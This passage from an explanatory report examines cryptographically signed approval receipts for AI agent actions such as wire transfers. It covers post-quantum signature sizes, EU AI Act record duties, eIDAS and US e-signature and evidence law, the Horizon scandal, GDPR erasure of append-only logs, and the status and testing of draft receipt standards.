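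Quantum computers would weaken digests much less than signatures. The best known quantum attack reduces the work of finding an input for a given SHA-256 digest from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still infeasible. A saved log root therefore remains good evidence after the log's signature on it has become worthless, provided independent parties can show when they saved it.

In August 2024, NIST published standards for two kinds of post-quantum signature, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Both take far more space:

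| Algorithm | Signature | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (in use today) | 64 bytes | 32 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes |

With ML-DSA-44, a Sello receipt would grow about sixfold, from 467 bytes to 2,823. For 100,000 receipts, the total would be 282 megabytes instead of 47, which an archive can easily store.

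NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would disallow today's elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The European Union's roadmap of June 2025 asks member states to move high-risk systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and as many others as feasible by 2035. DigiCert has published a plan to migrate its own infrastructure by 2029.

The approver's device may be the slowest part to change. Schrock's draft provides for two algorithms on phones and security keys, ES256 and Ed25519, and a quantum computer would break both. Post-quantum approvals will need a revised format and devices that support it. But the company can protect old receipts without replacing those devices. If it renews its timestamps with an authority that signs with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA while elliptic-curve signatures are still safe, the controller's signature from 2026 remains usable evidence.

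If a company must document a payment for seven years, it will no longer need the receipt by the 2035 deadline. A company that keeps approvals of 30-year loans or pension transfers will need them for longer, so it should already be asking its timestamp authority when it will offer post-quantum signatures.

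## Do laws and standards require or recognise such receipts?

The EU AI Act doesn't require a signed approval receipt, and the formats made for AI agents are still drafts. But European and US law would let the company or the bank use the controller's receipt as evidence, and some rules would make it easier to prove the receipt is genuine.

### The EU AI Act's record duties

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or identifies faces in a crowd. Paying suppliers isn't listed as a high-risk use, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the treasury agent.

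The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, protection against editing or checks by outsiders, so a row in the operator's database could satisfy it.

The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the closest the Act comes to a record of approval by two people. The log must identify them, but they don't have to sign it, so whoever runs the system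 could enter their names without their involvement.

For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organization that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

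Article 26 also requires these organizations to keep the system's logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. Article 19, as reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, sets the same minimum for providers. Six months is short for a payment dispute. If these rules covered the $2.4 million wire of 9 June, the company could delete its logs on 9 December, just as the reviewer was starting work. If only the operator held the logs, the company might have no duty to keep any. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

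In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply to its group is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the wording of the four articles but lets the Commission limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for some products if other EU laws protect people equally well. It also requires the Commission to request technical standards without undue delay, and those standards could set requirements beyond those in the Act.

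A receipt can be checked by its signature, but the EU's AI Act relies on regulators' powers to check companies' records. The EU's AI Office can enter the premises of the companies it supervises, copy their records, order them to preserve data, and fine them for misleading answers. A bank in a dispute with its customer has none of these powers.

### Electronic signatures in Europe

The EU's eIDAS regulation recognizes three levels of electronic signature:

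| Level | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that somebody uses to sign a record | A court can't reject it only because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signer, a way to identify the signer, a key that the signer can keep under sole control, and detection of later changes | The same, though it is usually more convincing |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider | The same as a handwritten signature |

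A class A signature in Schrock's format could well count as advanced, because the controller's phone holds the key and any later change to the order makes verification fail. The receipt contains only an identifier, so identifying the controller from the signature depends on the company's directory. A class C signature would probably not meet the sole-control requirement if the operator can sign without the controller.

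An ordinary passkey signature isn't a qualified electronic signature, because it has no qualified certificate. Where the law requires a handwritten signature or its equivalent, the controller could also sign the context's digest through a qualified signing service, but payment orders rarely need such a signature.

eIDAS calls an organization's signature a seal. If the bank put a qualified seal on its record of the order, a court would presume that the record was intact and came from the bank, unless somebody proved otherwise. A qualified timestamp creates a similar presumption about the date. For most companies the timestamp is probably the better purchase, since it costs little and addresses the hardest question after a key theft, which is whether the signature already existed.

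Since 2024, eIDAS has also covered electronic ledgers. If a supervised provider runs a qualified ledger, courts presume that its entries are intact and in the right order. An approval platform's own log wouldn't get this benefit automatically. The presumption also covers only the integrity and order of the entries, so it wouldn't show that the controller had authority to approve the wire.

### Electronic signatures and evidence in the United States

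The US ESIGN Act of 2000 does not divide electronic signatures into levels. An electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it. A click on "approve" can therefore be as valid in form as a passkey signature, but the difference between them matters when the controller denies having clicked.

Under ESIGN, a contract also isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The law doesn't specify how to prove that attribution, and a receipt could help do so.

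ESIGN has little bearing on the wire itself, because it excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including Article 4A. The security procedure that the company and the bank agree on would probably protect the company more than any signature statute. Article 4A lets that procedure use codes and encryption, so they could agree that the bank will release a wire above $100,000 only if the receipt passes the gate's checks. If the bank then paid without checking, it couldn't claim to have followed the procedure, and would normally have to refund an unauthorized payment.

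Agreeing to treat receipts as conclusive would also carry a risk for the company. If a thief used the controller's phone and PIN, the receipt would pass, and the bank would have followed the procedure. The company would then usually bear the loss, unless it could show that the thief hadn't obtained access through its staff or systems. A company that makes such an agreement should therefore insist on good enrollment and quick revocation.

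In a US federal court, a party must show that a record is what the party says it is. Since December 2017, two rules of evidence have let a qualified person do this with a written certification, so that no witness has to appear just to authenticate the record:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic process or system generates. The certification explains that the process produces an accurate result.
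- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The certification explains how a process of digital identification, usually a comparison of digests, shows that the copy matches the original.

The reviewer of the wire could use both. For the first, someone who understands the verifier would certify how it works and what result it gave. For the second, the reviewer would certify that the file presented in court has the same digest as the one in the bank's archive. A receipt that passes every mathematical check still needs such certification or a witness. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the material.

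These rules settle only whether a record is authentic. The other side can still object that it is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. The controller's approval may not be hearsay, because it is an instruction with legal effect rather than a report of an event. The bank's statement that it sent the money is a report, so it would probably have to qualify as a business record.

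Vermont law goes further by presuming that a blockchain record is authentic and its recorded date correct, once a qualified person supplies a declaration. The presumption doesn't extend to the truth or legal validity of the record's contents. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary log with a single operator either, because the law defines a blockchain as a decentralized consensus database.

### Authenticity, authority and intent

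A court that accepts the receipt as authentic has decided only that the controller's key signed this order. Under agency law, whether the controller could bind the company depends on what the company told the bank as well as on its internal rules. If the company had cut the controller's limit to $1 million the week before without telling the bank, the receipt would fail a check against the new policy, but the bank might still be entitled to rely on the controller's apparent authority. The company should therefore send policy changes to the bank promptly and keep proof that it did.

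ESIGN's intent requirement covers only whether a person intended to sign the record, which the controller clearly did, and not whether the controller meant to pay a thief's account that looked like the supplier's. To contest the payment on that second ground, the company would have to rely on the law of fraud or mistake, which often protects a bank that acted in good faith. In a dispute with an outside bank, a valid receipt could even weaken the company's position, because the company could no longer argue that nobody approved the payment.

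### Horizon

The British Post Office scandal shows the danger of courts trusting an operator's computer records too readily. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that the computer was working properly before using its records. Parliament dropped that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose.

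Around the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes reported that money was missing when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, for offenses such as theft and false accounting. Some went to prison, and many lost their savings or their homes.

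A sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to challenge the figures, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The trial went ahead without much of it, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In 2024, Parliament quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law.

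If sub-postmasters had signed each genuine transaction with their own keys, Fujitsu's remote insertions would have stood out because they had no such signature. Signatures would have been much less help with the bugs. Sub-postmasters had to confirm their branch accounts to keep trading, so some confirmed figures they knew were wrong, and prosecutors then used those confirmations against them. A signed receipt for a false balance would have been even stronger evidence against an innocent person. Any system that makes people sign figures it has calculated should let them see the underlying data and record a dispute.

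In January 2025, the UK government asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat software-generated records. It wanted to reconsider the presumption without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April. The consultation covered only criminal cases, so it wouldn't directly change a civil dispute like the one over the wire. In an English civil court, the operator could begin with the presumption on its side, but a controller's receipt that named a different account could overcome it.

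### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

An approval receipt contains personal data because it identifies the controller and shows when they were working and what they decided. If the agent gave a reason for its request, the receipt may also reveal details about a supplier or a customer. Schrock warns that such statements can leak sensitive information into records designed to be kept and shared, and recommends using rule identifiers instead of free text.

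The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, such as when an organization no longer needs it. The controller couldn't use this right to remove the receipt during the dispute, because the GDPR makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Once those exceptions no longer apply, the company has to delete the data, but deleting an entry from an append-only log breaks the log.

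The usual answer is to log only digests. In a log of eight receipts, the company can delete receipt 7 while the log keeps its digest, d₇. The root stays the same, and the proofs for the other seven receipts still work because they need only d₇, not the receipt itself. The deleted receipt contained a random nonce of at least 128 bits, so an attacker can't recover it by guessing its contents and checking each guess against d₇. That attack could work if the digest were of an account number alone.

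This works only if every copy of the receipt disappears. The bank, the auditor and the controller's phone may each have a copy that the company can't delete. Anyone who still has one can hash it and find the matching log entry. The log may also store the company's name and the time beside each digest. If the company has only one controller, a reader can learn something about that person from a row of late-night entries, even after the receipts have gone.

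European law doesn't treat every digest as anonymous either. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court held that coded data can be personal for an organization able to trace it to someone but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. By that reasoning, d₇ could be personal data for the company while it keeps the receipt, but not for a stranger who reads the log. In its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, the European Data Protection Board advised against storing personal data on a chain and said that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the GDPR. The Board would probably say the same about an append-only log.

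Encryption is a weaker solution. Sello puts encrypted receipts in a public log, and an owner could destroy the private key to make them unreadable. But the encrypted text would stay in the log, and anyone with a copy could read it if somebody later broke the encryption.

Under any design, once the receipt is deleted, d₇ alone proves nothing about who approved what. The company should therefore set a retention period for each kind of approval that lasts as long as somebody could still bring a claim. The AI Act doesn't settle how long that is, because data protection law can override its six-month minimum for logs. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026.

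### Where the standards stand

None of the three receipt drafts in the table has the endorsement of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF):

| Document | Latest version found | Formal status |
|---|---|---|
| EP authorization receipts (Schrock) | Version 12, 16 August 2026 | Individual draft, expires 17 February 2027 |
| Acta decision receipts (Farley) | Version 02, 28 June 2026 | Individual draft, expires 30 December 2026 |
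| Delegation receipts (Nelson) | Version 10, 13 June 2026 | Individual draft, expires 15 December 2026 |
| SCITT architecture for transparency logs | RFC 9943 | IETF proposed standard |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF. Schrock's is labelled "Standards Track", but that shows only what Schrock intends, and an earlier revision was labelled "Informational". The IETF's status page for version 11 of Schrock's draft lists no intended status, publication stream or responsible director. Farley and Nelson request only informational status, so their formats wouldn't become internet standards even if the IETF published them.

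Drafts also change quickly. Schrock published versions 11 and 12 a week apart. Version 11 added the shared random value for each approval attempt, and older receipts without it remain valid under the earlier rules. Two vendors could therefore both claim to support EP while one issues receipts that the other's gate must refuse. A contract that calls for EP receipts should name the exact version and receipt type, and attach a copy of the draft.

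The FIDO Alliance, the body behind passkeys, has more influence, but its work on agents covers AP2 and Verifiable Intent. That work could produce widely accepted mandates without providing a receipt for the approval of a corporate wire transfer or a database deletion. NIST's 2026 concept paper on agent identity doesn't set requirements or choose a format.

### What EP's tests cover

The project's three reference verifiers share one repository, so in the draft Schrock calls their agreement a consistency check and doesn't count them as independent implementations.

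The separately written Rust verifier passed 164 test vectors (sample inputs with known correct results) in July 2026. This is the best evidence so far that someone outside the project can build a working verifier. The project had fixed the digest of the test bundle, so anyone can confirm which tests the verifier passed. But the developer's account of building it predates the security changes in the tested version, so Schrock doesn't claim that the developer worked from the specification alone.

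Some parts of the draft have no tests. For example, if the controller delegates approvals to a deputy, the draft forbids the deputy from exceeding the controller's authority, but neither the reference software nor the test vectors exercise that rule yet.

The Rust result is also weak evidence that products from different vendors work together, because it covers only one program that gave the expected answers to files from Schrock's project. In a real payment, one vendor's platform might create the context, a second vendor's app might display it and collect the signature, and a third vendor might supply the bank's gate. The vendors would have to agree on how to write the amount, where to find the directory key, how to obtain the policy and who registers the random value for the attempt. A shared set of test files can leave all of this untested. Implementers could also confuse "EP-RECEIPT-v1"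 with "EP-AUTHORIZATION-RECEIPT-v1", which is a different format.

The IETF requires at least two independent, interoperating implementations and widespread use before it promotes a proposed standard to a full internet standard. EP is far from that stage, but a bank could use a similar test when choosing a product. It could ask two vendors to exchange receipts, including an expired one, one meant for another bank and one with a changed account number, and check whether each vendor's gate accepts the valid receipts and refuses the invalid ones.
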